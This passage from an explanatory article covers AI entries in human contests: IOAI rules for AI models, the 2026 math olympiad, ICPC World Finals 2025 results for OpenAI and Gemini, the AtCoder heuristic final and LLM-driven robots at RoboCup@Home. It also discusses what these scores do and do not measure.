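The International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence (IOAI) has since written rules for AI models. Its *AI Models Track Rules Format* (2026) requires the model to submit its own answers and to write a short report on each problem within 30 minutes of the day's end. Only preregistered representatives may submit official results, and the organisers rank models separately from students.

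The 2026 mathematical olympiad in Shanghai also had firmer rules for AI companies. GMA News' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest* reports that companies received the problems only after the students had finished and had to submit their solutions within a time limit. Two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced perfect scores, which only seven of 666 students achieved. Xiaohongshu said that the rules banned human intervention and that the organisers graded its solutions.

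By then the problems had become too easy to separate the best models. Deedy Das, an investor, said he gave them to four other AI systems and all four scored 42 out of 42.

### Programming against people

Marking was less open to dispute at the World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, held in Baku in September 2025, because a program runs each solution on hidden tests. Teams of three university students had five hours to solve 12 problems, and the best team solved 11. OpenAI reported that its models solved all 12, and Google reported that Gemini solved 10. Neither company's entry was ranked against the students, and Gemini worked remotely and started ten minutes after them.

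OpenAI's system solved 11 problems on its first submission and needed nine submissions for the last. The contest adds 20 minutes to a team's time for each rejected attempt at a problem it later solves, so a live score reflects errors that a count of solved problems would leave out. But each student team shared one computer, and a time limit in hours is a poor measure of how much computing an AI company used. Hidden tests also don't measure whether another programmer could understand or maintain the code.

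The Japanese programming contest company AtCoder set a more open-ended problem at its heuristic final in Tokyo in July 2025. Competitors had ten hours to write a program for an optimisation problem whose best answer was impractical to find, so they could keep improving their scores until the end. The Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak won, and OpenAI's entry came second, ahead of the other human finalists.

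Dębiak's score was about 9.5% higher than the LLM system's. The problem had no fixed maximum score, so it could separate top competitors who might all have got full marks on an ordinary programming test. But the final had only one problem, held on a single day. It showed that one person could beat that system on that problem, and a different problem might have reversed the order.

### Back in the apartment

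RoboCup@Home now lets robots use online computing services, including LLMs. The referee applies the same rules whether a robot's plan comes from an LLM or a hand-written program.

The General Purpose Service Robot test can partly separate planning from execution, because a robot gets points for understanding a command and more for carrying it out. A robot asked for a coke might plan the task perfectly and then fail to grasp the can. It would get full marks on an offline planning test but miss the largest share of the points in the competition. The score doesn't isolate the LLM's contribution, since the teams' robots also differ in their arms, cameras and other software. To measure that contribution, a team would have to run the same robot with two different models.

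The live setting also tests whether a robot can reach its LLM. The restaurant may have no wireless network, so a robot that depends on an online LLM needs its own internet connection or a smaller model on board. Its developers might never notice this problem in a laboratory with good internet access.
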